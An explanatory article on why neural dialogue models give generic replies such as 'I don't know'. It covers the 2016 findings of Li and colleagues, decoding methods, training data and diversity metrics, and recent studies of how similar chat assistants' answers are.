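# Generic replies in dialogue systems: the 2016 findings, their causes and the methods proposed against them

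## How a dialogue model learns and chooses its replies

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. ELIZA, an early example from 1966, matched keywords in the user's typing against hand-written rules. Around 2015, several groups of researchers turned to neural dialogue models, which learn how to reply from millions of human exchanges instead of following hand-written rules.

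These models very often replied "I don't know" or "I'm OK", whatever the message. Such replies are generic, meaning that they fit almost any message and so have little to do with the one they answer. They are also called dull, safe, universal or stock replies. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) documented this fault, suggested a cause and tried a remedy. Much later work starts from their paper, which came out at a conference in 2016. Li and colleagues grant that an occasional "I don't know" might go unnoticed in a natural conversation. However, a system that gives only generic replies will strike people as uncooperative.

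### One message through a 2015 model

"What are you doing?" is one of the messages that Li and colleagues tried on their own sequence-to-sequence model. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) had used this design for machine translation in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*. Vinyals and Le (2015) applied it to conversation in *A Neural Conversational Model*, with the message in place of the foreign sentence and the reply in place of its translation.

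The model has an encoder and a decoder. Both are recurrent neural networks, which read text one word at a time and carry a list of numbers, the state, from each word to the next. The encoder converts "What" into a list of 1,000 numbers and uses them to update the state, then does the same with "are", "you", "doing" and the question mark. Its final state therefore depends on the entire message.

The decoder starts from that state. It computes a score for every word in its vocabulary (100,000 words, in the subtitle model of Vinyals and Le) and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Suppose the program picks "I". The decoder takes in "I", updates its state and produces a fresh set of probabilities for the second word, and so on until the program picks a special symbol that marks the end of the sentence. The probability of a whole reply $T$ to a message $S$ is the product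 of the probabilities of its words $t_1, t_2, \dots$:

$$p(T\mid S)=\prod_{k} p(t_k\mid S,\,t_1,\dots,t_{k-1})$$

These probabilities are useless until the model is trained. The training program runs the model on pairs of lines from human conversations. For the pair "What are you doing?" and "Cooking dinner", it looks up the probability that the decoder gave to "Cooking" as the first word, to "dinner" after "Cooking", and to the end symbol after that. It adds up the negative logarithms of these three probabilities to get the loss. A word with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a word with probability 0.01 adds 4.61. The program then shifts the model's internal numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and moves on to more pairs.

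This is maximum likelihood training. Since the probabilities must add up to one, raising one lowers others, and the model's probabilities end up roughly matching how often each reply follows a message in the training data. If the message occurs 100 times and 30 of the human replies are "Nothing", the loss is lowest when "Nothing" has a probability of 0.30.

The loss does not measure whether a reply is interesting or keeps a conversation going. Vinyals and Le acknowledged this, writing that their model conversed well "despite optimizing the wrong objective function". They considered the objective wrong because people talk to exchange information over many turns, whereas the model learns to predict the next line.

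### From probabilities to one reply

The trained model supplies probabilities, and a separate procedure called decoding turns them into a reply. Different decoding procedures can produce different replies from the same model. The table gives invented probabilities for a toy model that has only six possible replies to "What are you doing?". Each word's probability is conditional on the words before it, and the table leaves out the end symbol.

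| Reply | First word | Second word | Third word | Whole reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I don't know | 0.40 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| I'm going home | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| I'm cooking dinner | 0.50 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.175 |
| I'm busy | 0.50 | 0.25 | none | 0.125 |
| Nothing | 0.10 | none | none | 0.10 |
| I forget | 0.40 | 0.10 | none | 0.04 |

Greedy decoding takes the most probable word at every step. In the table, it starts with "I'm" (0.50 against 0.40 for "I"), continues with "going", and returns "I'm going home". "I don't know" is more probable as a whole, because "don't know" is nearly certain after "I", but greedy decoding discards "I" at the first step.

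Checking every possible reply would avoid the mistake, but there are too many to check. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that their number grows as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the reply's length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, there are 10^50 possible ten-word replies.

Beam search is the usual compromise. At each step it extends every partial reply it has kept by one word, then keeps a fixed number of the best results. That number is the beam size. With a beam size of two, the search on the toy model keeps "I'm" and "I" after one word. After two words it keeps "I don't" (0.36) and "I'm going" (0.20). It ends with "I don't know" ranked first and "I'm going home" second. A ranked set of finished replies is called an N-best list.

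Sutskever and colleagues found that a beam size of two already gave most of the benefit of beam search in translation. Li and colleagues used a beam size of 200 for their dialogue model. For "What are you doing?", the top replies in their N-best list were "I don't know" (−0.86), "I don't know!" (−1.03) and "Nothing" (−1.06). The list also included "I'm going home" (−1.09) and "I'm talking to you" (−1.10). The scores are average log-probabilities per word, so a score closer to zero means a more probable reply. The geometric mean probability per word is about 0.42 for "I don't know" and 0.33 for "I'm talking to you". The search therefore found specific replies, but their scores were modestly lower than those of the generic ones.

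Random sampling draws each word with a chance proportional to its probability, instead of searching for the most probable reply. Over 100 runs, the toy model would return "I don't know" about 36 times, "I'm cooking dinner" 17 or 18 times, and occasionally "I forget".

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, describe the common ways to restrain the lottery:

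- Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable words.
- Nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of words whose probabilities reach a chosen total. With a total of 0.9, the toy model could start with "I'm" or "I" but never with "Nothing".
- Temperature reshapes the probabilities before the draw. At a temperature of 0.5 the toy model's first-word probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 become about 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02, and as the temperature approaches zero the result approaches greedy decoding.

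The decoding method matters just as much in real models. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes. Beam search with a beam size of 32 got stuck repeating the name of a Mexican university, while unrestricted sampling from the same opening produced nonsense about "Bolivian Cavalleros". Li and colleagues knew that sampling would make replies more varied, but they thought it only added noise to an inadequate objective. They preferred to look for a better objective and optimise it exactly.

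### Film subtitles and Twitter

Much of the dialogue used to train these models came from film and television subtitles rather than real conversations. Vinyals and Le trained on 62 million sentences from OpenSubtitles, a public collection of these subtitles. *Neural Discourse Modeling of Conversations* (2016) considered three cleaner sources but used subtitles because the cleaner collections had far fewer conversations or much shorter ones.

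The worst defect of subtitle files is that they carry no speaker names. Vinyals and Le assumed that each line came from a different character than the line before, and Li and colleagues did the same. If one character shouts "What are you doing?" and then "Put that down!", the training program treats the second line as a reply to the first. Lison and Bibauw (2017), in *Not All Dialogues are Created Equal*, warn that a model may in this way learn to continue a speaker's turn instead of answering it. "Get out of the way" and "Oh my god!" in the N-best list above look like examples, since they read more like the questioner's next line than like an answer, though a rude answer is also possible.

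Working out who speaks each line in the subtitle files is hard. A classifier in *Empathetic Dialog Generation with Fine-Grained Intents* (2021) that judged whether two consecutive lines belonged to the same character was right 76.69% of the time. Lison and Bibauw matched subtitles against the scripts of 1,069 films and 6,398 television episodes, which name the speakers. They kept only two-person exchanges that contained no character names or rare words, which left 95,624 reliable pairs, about 0.1% of the corpus. Li and colleagues kept the noisy subtitles for training and tested on film scripts with named speakers.

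Neighbouring lines may also come from different scenes or even different shows, as *A Repository of Conversational Datasets* (2019) cautions about its 441 million English lines. The files contain scene descriptions and other text that nobody speaks, according to *Deep Learning Based Chatbot Models* (2019). Lison and Bibauw add that characters' names have little meaning for a model without access to the film, and that a substantial portion of the lines are stock replies.

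The other large corpus came from Twitter. Li and colleagues trained on 23 million snippets from the summer of 2012, each containing a message, its reply and the turn before them. Twitter records which tweet answers which, so the speaker problem mostly disappears. But the text is full of odd symbols and expressions, and the organisers of *End-to-end Conversation Modeling Track in DSTC6* (2017), a research competition, had participants clean it the same way so that systems could be compared fairly. Twitter also required researchers to delete tweets that their writers had withdrawn, so later teams could not retrain on exactly the same conversations. According to Gao, Galley and Li (2018), in *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI*, one collection from 2013 had lost about a quarter of its tweets by 2015.

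Even in a perfectly clean corpus, a message can have many correct replies with different meanings, whereas a French sentence has only a handful of good English translations, all with the same meaning. "How old are you?" has as many correct replies as there are ages, and Gao and colleagues point out that the training data contain "23", "27" and "40" as replies from different people.

### Informative and diverse, across messages and within one

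In *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization*, Zhang, Galley and colleagues (2018) distinguished two easily confused complaints about dull models, that their replies are uninformative and that they lack diversity. A model that answers "I don't know", "I haven't a clue" and "I couldn't tell you" on different occasions gives diverse but uninformative replies. Another might say "I like music" every time the subject comes up and never "I like jazz". Its replies are informative, since they relate to the question, but not diverse.

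Zhang and colleagues measure how informative a reply is by how much it reduces uncertainty about the message, or roughly, how well someone who saw only the reply could guess the message. Li's later dissertation, *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), makes the same point about "I don't know", which can follow nearly any question and so gives almost no clue to which one was asked.

A dialogue model can repeat itself in two ways. It may give the same reply to many different messages, which is the fault that Li and colleagues described, or it may give nearly identical replies when it answers one message many times. Either can occur without the other. A model that always answers "Paris" when the user asks for the capital of France repeats itself completely on that message, which is not a problem. A model that draws at random from twenty ways of saying it doesn't know varies its wording when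 it answers one message repeatedly, but its replies to different messages are much the same.

Li and colleagues wanted a single non-trivial reply, whereas earlier work had tried to produce several outputs that differed from one another. When they added a technique from that earlier work, the wording varied more but the meaning did not, with "I don't know" becoming "I haven't a clue". Their model used beam search, which involves no chance and always returns the same reply to the same message. Whether replies to the same message vary matters mainly for programs that choose words by sampling.

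### Distinct-1, distinct-2 and BLEU

Three scores recur in this literature. To see how they work, suppose a model answers "What are you doing?" with "I'm cooking dinner" and "What is your name?" with "I don't know".

Distinct-1 is the number of different words in a set of replies divided by the total number of words. The replies "I'm cooking dinner" and "I don't know" contain six words, all different, so distinct-1 is 6/6, or 1. Distinct-2 is the number of different pairs of neighbouring words, also divided by the total number of words. There are four pairs ("I'm cooking", "cooking dinner", "I don't", "don't know"), so distinct-2 is 4/6, or 0.67. If the model had answered "I don't know" both times, the scores would be 3/6 and 2/6. If it had answered "I don't know" and "Haven't a clue", they would again be 1 and 0.67, because the scores don't measure whether a reply is informative.

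Both scores fall as the set grows, because common words recur, so they can be compared only between sets of similar size. Li and colleagues measured a distinct-1 of 0.023 with beam search and 0.032 with greedy decoding on a Twitter test set of about 2,000 messages.

BLEU compares a model's replies with human ones. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) devised it for machine translation.

1. Count the model's words that also occur in the human reply to the same message. "I'm" and "cooking" do, so the single-word precision is 2/6. A repeated word earns credit only as often as the human reply contains it.
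2. Do the same for pairs of words. Only "I'm cooking" matches, so the precision is 1/4.
3. Take the geometric mean of the precisions, which is about 0.29.
4. Multiply by a penalty if the replies are too short. The model used 6 words where the humans used 8, so the penalty is $e^{1-8/6}$, about 0.72. The score is about 0.21, or 21 on the hundred-point scale that most papers use.

The standard version compares sequences of up to four words. It would give this example a score of zero, because no three-word sequence matches and a geometric mean is zero if any of its terms is zero. Papineni and colleagues meant the score for whole test sets, where that hardly ever happens.

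Dialogue models get much lower BLEU scores than translation models. Sutskever and colleagues reached 34.81 on English-to-French translation, while Li and colleagues' ordinary sequence-to-sequence model got 4.31 on Twitter. The test sets differ, so the exact gap means little, but a low dialogue score is expected because a good reply can share no words with the human one. Researchers disagree about how well this word overlap matches human judgments.

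### What changed with chat assistants

The chat assistants of 2025 and 2026 learn in two stages. Developers first train a very large network to predict the next word across a huge body of general text, most of it not conversation. This is still maximum likelihood training, but the text is not paired into messages and replies. GPT-2, small by present standards, learned from 40 gigabytes of web pages. In the second stage, post-training, developers tune the model on example answers to users' requests and then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more probable. The ratings may come from people's preferences between answers, often through a second model that predicts those preferences, or from an automatic check, such as whether the solution to a maths problem is correct. The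 target in this stage is therefore a high score from raters or checkers rather than the text that people happened to write next. Assistants also commonly sample their replies, so researchers can measure how similar the replies to a single message are. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025), models gave fewer different answers per question after reinforcement learning, even on questions that they had not yet answered correctly.

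## Counts of repeated replies, in 2016 and in current chat models

### Early sightings

Researchers noticed the stock replies before anyone counted them. Li and colleagues credit three papers from mid-2015 with reporting them earlier. Sordoni, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Neural Network Approach to Context-Sensitive Generation of Conversational Responses*, trained a reply generator on Twitter conversations. Vinyals and Le listed "simple, short, sometimes unsatisfying answers" among the drawbacks of their subtitle model. They printed several conversations with it, including one about morality in which four of the model's 19 replies contain "I don't know". Because they chose which conversations to print, four in 19 is not an estimate of how often the model said this.

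Serban, Sordoni and colleagues (2015), in *Building End-To-End Dialogue Systems Using Generative Hierarchical Neural Network Models*, trained dialogue models on film scripts. Most of the replies found by beam search were generic, such as "I don't know" or "I'm sorry", though the paper gives no exact figure. After the line "What's the matter, honey?", for example, their model returned "I don't know". The character in the film says "Oh", which is hardly more informative. Replies sampled at random from the same model, however, contained many topic-specific words and often kept to the subject. A count of generic replies therefore depends on the decoding method as well as the model, and the counts below come from several decoding methods.

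The fault also appeared outside film dialogue and outside English. An early prototype of Gmail's suggested replies kept offering "I love you". Mou, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence to Backward and Forward Sequences*, called the fault the "universal reply" problem. They trained a sequence-to-sequence model on 500,000 message-reply pairs from Baidu Tieba, a Chinese forum. When a user wrote that they had passed a university's second-round exam, the model replied "Me too!"

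Mou and colleagues also compared the model's replies with human ones on 27,871 test messages. For each character in a reply, they took the negative base-2 logarithm of its frequency in the training data, so that common characters scored low, and averaged the scores. The model's replies averaged 6.96 bits per character and the human replies 8.83. The gap of 1.87 bits means that a typical character in a model reply was about 3.7 times as common as one in a human reply. The model's replies were also shorter, averaging 5.6 characters against 9.2. These results show that the replies were bland but not that they were repetitive, since a model could write thousands of different short replies out of common characters.

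### The ranked lists and the four strings

Li and colleagues published candidate replies to three simple questions, with a score for each. The model was trained on 20 million pairs of subtitle lines, and the scores are again average log-probabilities per word.

| Message | Top of the list | Specific replies from lower down |
|---|---|---|
| What are you doing? | I don't know. (−0.86); I don't know! (−1.03); Nothing. (−1.06); Get out of the way (−1.09) | I'm going home. (−1.09); I'm talking to you. (−1.10) |
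| What is your name? | I don't know. (−0.91); I don't know! (−0.92); I don't know, sir. (−0.92); Oh, my god! (−0.97) | My name is Robert. (−1.55); My name is John. (−1.58); My name's John. (−1.59) |
| How old are you? | I don't know. (−0.79); I'm fine. (−1.06); I'm all right. (−1.17); I'm not sure. (−1.17) | Twenty-five. (−1.64); Five. (−1.66); Eight. (−1.71) |

"I don't know" ranks first for all three questions, and for the second, it and slight variations of it take the top three places. The gap between generic and specific replies is much wider for the second and third questions than for the first. For "What is your name?", the geometric mean probability per word is about 0.40 for "I don't know" and 0.21 for "My name is Robert". The model still assigned usable probability to names and ages.

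Li and colleagues picked the table's lower-ranked replies by hand, so the table shows that specific candidates existed but not how many there were or how far down the list a reader would have to go to find them. It also covers only three questions, too few to show how often the top reply is generic overall.

For that, Li and colleagues counted the replies their ordinary sequence-to-sequence model generated in the OpenSubtitles experiment. Four strings made up 32% of them:

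- "I don't know"
- "I don't think that is a good idea"
- "Oh my god"
- "I don't know what you are talking about"

Roughly 640 of the about 2,000 test messages, which came from film scripts, would have received one of four replies. Li and colleagues printed ten randomly chosen test messages with their replies. Three of the ten, including "I'm losing my grip," received the reply "I don't know what you are talking about."

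The low distinct-1 score on the same test set, 0.0056, is also evidence of repetition. If the replies averaged eight words, they would contain only about 90 different words in total.

The 32% figure might have been lower if the test set had included more short greetings. Li and colleagues kept only test pairs in which the message and the human reply each had 6 to 18 words. They observed that the model gave reasonable replies to simple messages such as "How are you doing?" but became duller as the messages grew more complex.

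### Why 32% and 0.45% cannot be divided

Li and colleagues also report that 0.45% of the sentences in their OpenSubtitles training data contain "I don't know". The 32% is 71 times this figure, but that does not mean the model produced the phrase 71 times as often as people do.

The 32% is the share of replies that match one of four strings in full, and two of those strings do not contain "I don't know". The 0.45% is the share of sentences that contain the phrase anywhere, including sentences such as "I don't know where he parked the car". The 32% was measured on replies to about 2,000 selected test messages, and the 0.45% on the training sentences, regardless of their length or what came before them.

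An amplification factor requires the same measure for the model and for people, such as the share of replies to the same messages that are exactly "I don't know". Li and colleagues don't give this share for either, but their figures allow a weaker inference. The two strings that contain the phrase together make up at most 0.45% of the training sentences, so if they account for at least a tenth of the 32%, the model overproduced them about sevenfold or more. It seems very likely that they account for that much, since they make up five of the ten randomly chosen replies.

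*Improving Neural Response Diversity with Frequency-Aware Cross-Entropy Loss* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2019) compares the first words of human and model replies. In the training data, 14% of the human replies began with "I". The model began 74% of its replies with "I" on one set of held-out messages and 72% on another, about five times the human share.

The other common openings, "you", "we", "he" and "it", each began 3% to 6% of the human replies and 2% to 5% of the model's. The extra replies beginning with "I" replaced replies with less common openings. About 71% of the human replies began with a word other than "I", "you", "we", "he" or "it", compared with about 15% of the model's replies on the test messages.

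Replies that start with "I" are not always generic, as "I'm cooking dinner" shows. But Jiang and colleagues found a similar shift in word frequencies within the replies. The contraction "'m" was the 35th most frequent token in the human replies and the third most frequent in the model's, while "not" went from 32nd to fourth. Replies such as "I'm not sure" would produce this pattern. The comparison is imperfect because the human replies answered the training messages and the model's replies answered other ones, but this difference is unlikely to account for a fivefold gap.

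### Sending one message many times

Studies of chat assistants usually do the reverse, sending the same message many times, to one model or to many, and checking how much the answers differ. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) and *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used open-ended requests, many of them from ChatGPT users. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked for single words. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the replies behind *Artificial Hivemind* and collected new ones.

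| Study | Messages | Models | Replies per model to each message | Test for sameness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,100 open-ended requests | 20 | 10 | A classifier judges whether a second reply would be of use to someone who had seen the first |
| Jiang and colleagues (2025) | 100 open-ended requests | More than 70 | 50 | A numerical similarity score |
| Parikh | 96 requests for one word | 105 | 8 | The same word |
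| Schaeffer and colleagues | 12 requests for a metaphor | 15 | 50 | A similarity score, and labels for the idea in each reply |

Zhang and colleagues measured how similar a model's replies to the same message are. Out of ten replies, the 2024 models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave an average of 2.88 and 1.76 meaningfully different ones, respectively. Some much smaller models scored higher, including Llama 3.2 1B with 6.74, but some of the variety came from poor answers. On a second score, which also takes quality into account and has a maximum of 10, Llama 3.2 1B got 2.81 and GPT-4o got 3.27.

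The counts depend on an imperfect classifier. Zhang and colleagues report that it agreed with human labels on 79% of 100 held-out pairs, although their appendix gives 71%. Small differences between models are therefore unreliable, but the gap between two answers and seven is too wide for classifier errors alone to explain.

Zhang and colleagues also collected a human baseline, in which eight of the researchers answered 100 of the prompts. Their answers were more varied than those of most models. Asked for the best car to get in 2023, each person named a different car, while GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five replies printed in the paper. When GPT-4o was asked to roll an imaginary 20-sided die, all five of its answers were between 13 and 17.

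The human comparison sets a group of people against a single model. Zhang and colleagues point out that one person asked about cars repeatedly would probably also keep giving the same answer. The result matters mainly because an assistant has millions of users, who will hear fewer different opinions from it than they would from millions of people. Die rolls are different, because even one person rolling a die repeatedly should get varied numbers.

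### One word from 105 models

Parikh's prompts had the form "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to systems released in autumn 2026, such as GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, and "hammer" made up 95% for tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the total. When the prompt was "Pick a word", "serendipity" accounted for 372 of 816 answers (46%).

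Parikh pooled the answers of all models, so these figures mix repetition by one model with agreement between models. To measure agreement alone, Parikh took only each model's most frequent answer in each of 14 categories that have full human data. On average, 75% of models shared the most common of these answers, whereas 34% of people gave the most common human answer.

The human data come from US undergraduates who, around 2004, listed as many members of each category as they could. Parikh used only the first item on each person's list. The models' answers were more concentrated than the people's in 18 of 20 shared categories. For trees, 31% of the people listed "oak" first. Of the exceptions, only countries has a clear cause, since 66% of the US students named the United States, while models named it twice in 820 answers. A more varied group of people would probably have spread its answers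 further, but the procedures also differed, since the students wrote lists and the models were asked for one word.

The agreement does not seem to come from asking for a single word. Parikh also sent the prompts without that instruction and recorded the first answer in each longer reply, and "oak" again made up 95% of the answers. When models did not give the most common answer, they tended to agree on another one. For example, 91% of the answers to the condiment prompt other than "ketchup" were "mustard".

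Parikh scored each model by how improbable its answers were given the other models' answers, in bits, where each extra bit halves the probability. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the most conventional answers, at 1.00 bit, a typical probability of one half. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, gave the least conventional, at 5.30 bits, or about one in 40. Much of the variety in models like Phi-4 came from random sampling. When Parikh requested a temperature of zero, Phi-4's score dropped to 3.32 bits.

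Unlike "I don't know" in the subtitle data, the favourites were usually not the most common words. "Potato" is more common than "carrot" in general text, but it made up only 4 of the 828 vegetable answers, while "carrot" made up 92%. The favourite was the answer most common in general text in only 14 of the 96 categories, and "serendipity" ranked 113th of 122 by this measure.

### Similarity scores and what to compare them with

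Exact matching does not work for longer replies, because two models can express the same idea in different words. Jiang, Chai and colleagues therefore used an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two replies is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the lists point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated.

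The average similarity over all pairs of a model's 50 replies to a request exceeded 0.8 for 79% of the combinations of model and request. Replies from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. Some overlaps were word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, asked to describe an iPhone case, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

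The best-known example in the paper is the prompt "Write a metaphor about time". Jiang and colleagues plotted 50 replies from each of 25 models and found two groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Whether 0.8 is high depends on the score expected without unusual repetition. Jiang and colleagues mention that random pairs of replies, mostly to different requests, score between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this comparison is too easy, since any two sensible answers to the same request share a subject and vocabulary. In the current text of *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues concede part of the point, describing the random pairs as a guide to the scale and not as a matched baseline.

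Schaeffer and colleagues looked for a fairer baseline in 43 models' replies to 50 of the original requests. They selected pairs that answer the same request with different ideas, such as a metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief. They found these pairs in two ways, by grouping the embeddings automatically and, for 15 of the requests, by having Claude Fable 5 label each reply's main idea. The median similarity was 0.72 with the first method and 0.70 with the second, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs passed the 0.8 mark.

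That removes much but not all of the apparent effect. In one of the original tests, 61.2% of pairs had a similarity above 0.8, still two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also got an average similarity of 0.805 within models in their own newer set, so the original measurement holds up, though they dispute what it means.

They also had Claude Fable 5 identify what each reply compared time to. Of 750 new replies, 80.5% used a river and 13.6% a weaver. Of 2,150 replies supplied by the original researchers, 90.2% used a river and 3.3% weaving. The description of two groups therefore looks wrong. One metaphor dominates and the rest are much less common, so the models seem more repetitive on this prompt than that description suggested. However, time was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

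The dispute lacks a set of human answers. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so people might often choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to crowdsource human replies to three prompts, but discarded the results because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Parikh's comparison with students avoids this problem because the students' lists predate chat assistants, but it covers only single words.

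### Sameness across messages in current models

Li and colleagues reported that models gave the same reply to many different messages. None of these four studies directly measures that fault. When models repeatedly answered "oak", they were always answering the same question.

The closest thing to a measurement is the comparison that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised. It is a poor baseline for judging how similar replies to the same message are, but it shows how similar replies to different messages are. When they repeated it on the 43 models, the median similarity was 0.11, and only 0.05% of pairs exceeded 0.8. The median was almost the same when both replies in a pair came from the same model.

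The 2015 subtitle model would have produced far more repeated replies. Four strings make up 32% of its replies. If they were equally common, each would account for 8%, and the chance that two randomly chosen replies were the same one of these strings would be $4 \times 0.08^2$, or about 2.6%. Any uneven split makes the chance higher. So at least about 2.6% of its reply pairs were identical, about 50 times the share of pairs in the newer models that were even closely similar.

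This is a rough comparison because the messages were so different. The newer models answered detailed requests that practically require a specific reply, such as one for a blurb introducing a religion called The Next Exodus Society, while the subtitle model answered isolated film lines, to which a vague reply is often acceptable. A fairer test would be to send a current assistant a few thousand ordinary conversational lines and compare its most frequent replies with those of people answering the same lines.

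A similarity score for whole replies could also miss a repeated structure, such as opening every answer with sympathy and closing with an offer of more help. Parikh cites a study by Gueorguieva and colleagues in which six models shared a single template for empathetic replies. This finding is closer to the 2016 complaint than any of the counts above, although a template can leave room for details that fit the message.

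## Why the most probable reply is often a generic one

Li and colleagues attributed the stock replies at the top of their ranked lists partly to frequency. Generic phrases are common in conversation and any one specific reply is rare, so a model that matches human behaviour will rank the generic phrase higher. They also blamed the objective, which favours replies that are probable given the message but does not account for whether the message is probable given the reply. Other researchers have since blamed errors in training, the way a model chooses and orders words, and, in chat assistants, the rewards used in post-training. Papers often treat these explanations as one, but they lead to different predictions.

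### How a 2% reply comes first

Suppose that 2% of people answer a message with "I don't know", and the other 98% are split evenly among 490 specific replies. A perfectly accurate model gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.02 and each specific reply 0.002. The generic reply is therefore ten times as probable as any other, although 98% of people say something else.

Suppose people answer a message with "I don't know" 2% of the time and give every other reply less often. Beam search looks for the most probable reply, so it returns "I don't know" every time, unless it drops the opening word early in the search. Random sampling returns it only 2% of the time, as people do. A frequent phrase in the data is enough to make beam search repeat it, even when nothing has gone wrong in training.

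More generally, let the generic reply have a share $g$ and let $n$ equally common specific replies divide up the rest. The generic reply ranks first whenever

$$g>\frac{1-g}{n},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n>\frac{1-g}{g}.$$

When $g$ is 2%, 50 specific replies are enough. When $g$ is 0.45%, the share of subtitle sentences that contain "I don't know", 222 are needed.

Real replies are not equally common, and a generic reply is the most probable only if it is more common than every specific one. If 3% of people had said "Cooking", that would have been the most probable reply. The problem therefore arises with messages that have many good answers, not with questions that have one dominant answer. Different wordings of the same answer also split its probability. For example, "My name is John" and "My name's John" are separate entries in Li and colleagues' list.

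The scores in that list suggest that the 2015 subtitle model resembled this example. For "What is your name?", the average log-probability of "I don't know" was −0.91 per word. The reply has three to six words, depending on whether punctuation, the "n't" and the end symbol count separately, so its total probability was somewhere between 0.4% and 7%. "My name is Robert", at −1.55 per word, had a total probability between 0.01% and 0.2%. "I don't know" was tens of times more probable than any name but still improbable, so sampling would seldom have returned it.

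Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, gave a general form of the argument. (MAP, or maximum a posteriori, here means searching for the most probable output.) In their example, a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training examples come from a set of 10 bad outputs, and the rest come evenly from a set of good ones. If there are 20 good outputs, as for a simple sentence to translate, the most probable output is a good one as long as $\varepsilon$ is below 1/3. If there are $2^{100}$ good outputs, as there might be for the abstract of a scientific paper, the most probable output is a bad one unless $\varepsilon$ is below $7.9\times10^{-30}$. In this second case, with one bad example in a trillion, an exact search would return a bad output every time, while sampling would return one about once in a trillion tries.

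They then used an exact search, which avoids the shortcuts of beam search, to find the most probable outputs of real models. For a Chinese-to-English translation model, the most probable output was an empty string for 57.7% of the sentences. For LLaMA-7B, a general language model from 2023, it was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions. An empty string is the extreme case of a reply that fits any message. The rates were lower for Alpaca (16%) and Guanaco (7.7%), two versions of LLaMA trained further on example answers. One would expect this, because none of those answers were empty.

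The pattern within these results supports the argument better than the totals do. Most of the instructions for which LLaMA's most probable output was not empty were factual questions with a single answer. For Alpaca and Guanaco, the instructions that produced an empty output were generally open-ended. The translation model's most probable output was also empty more often for longer sentences. The probability of the empty string fell as sentences grew longer, but the number of possible good translations grew faster than that probability fell. Even when the most probable output was empty, there were good translations among the less probable ones. When Yoshida and colleagues restricted the search to outputs of one fixed length, up to 12 tokens (words or pieces of words), the most probable translation was nearly always fluent and relevant, unless the length was too short for a full sentence.

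Research on machine translation provides independent support. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) found that translation models reproduce various statistics of human translations well, while beam search output departs from those statistics. The most probable translations accounted for so little of the total probability that Eikema and Aziz considered the top one "essentially arbitrary".

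Sampling can also fail, as Yoshida and colleagues illustrate with 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled. A perfect model of these stories makes ten errors per sample on average, and only about one sample in 38,000 has none, although the single most probable story is free of errors. (The paper gives the chance of an error-free sample as $10^{-100}$, but $0.9^{100}$ is about $2.7\times10^{-5}$.) Sampling fails when the bad outputs are many and varied, whereas searching for the most probable output fails when they are few and repetitive.

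Generic replies can therefore rank first without any training error, though the dialogue models of 2015 may still have had errors. Hardly anyone answers "What is your name?" with "I don't know", yet that reply ranked first for this question too. One possible reason is that the next line in the subtitle files often isn't an answer. If many of the lines after "What is your name?" are unrelated to it, they will include "I don't know" at roughly its usual rate, while the real answers divide among hundreds of names. In that case the model would again be an accurate model of bad data. The other possibility is that the model had learned the data badly.

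### Loss imbalance and over-confidence

Jiang and colleagues, who counted the replies beginning with "I", attribute generic replies to training. "I" makes up 3% of the words in their human replies, whereas a rare word might make up 0.001%. If the average loss per occurrence is the same for both, "I" contributes 3,000 times as much to the total training loss. Jiang and colleagues call this loss imbalance and conclude that it makes the model favour frequent words. The effect should be greatest for the first word, when no earlier words in the reply narrow the options. A frequent first word then restricts the rest of the reply, making a stock phrase likely.

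The assumption of equal average loss is unrealistic. A model that knew only how common each word is would have a loss of 3.51 on "I" and 11.5 on the rare word, which reduces the ratio from 3,000 to about 900, still a large imbalance. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the assumption fails early in training. They think this is probably why a new loss function they built on the argument gave no consistent gains when they trained a model with it from scratch, although it helped when they used it to refine a finished model.

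There is a more serious gap in the argument. A large total loss does not by itself make a model overestimate a word. Suppose a certain context occurs $N$ times in the training data and word $w$ comes next in $n_w$ of those cases. Each time $w$ comes next, training pushes its score up. Every time the context occurs, whatever comes next, training also pushes the score down in proportion to the model's current probability $p_w$. The net push is

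$$n_w - N\,p_w,$$

which is zero when $p_w=n_w/N$, the word's true frequency. Frequent words get a bigger push up and a bigger push down. To overestimate them, a model needs some further fault. For instance, training might stop before the rarer words have caught up.

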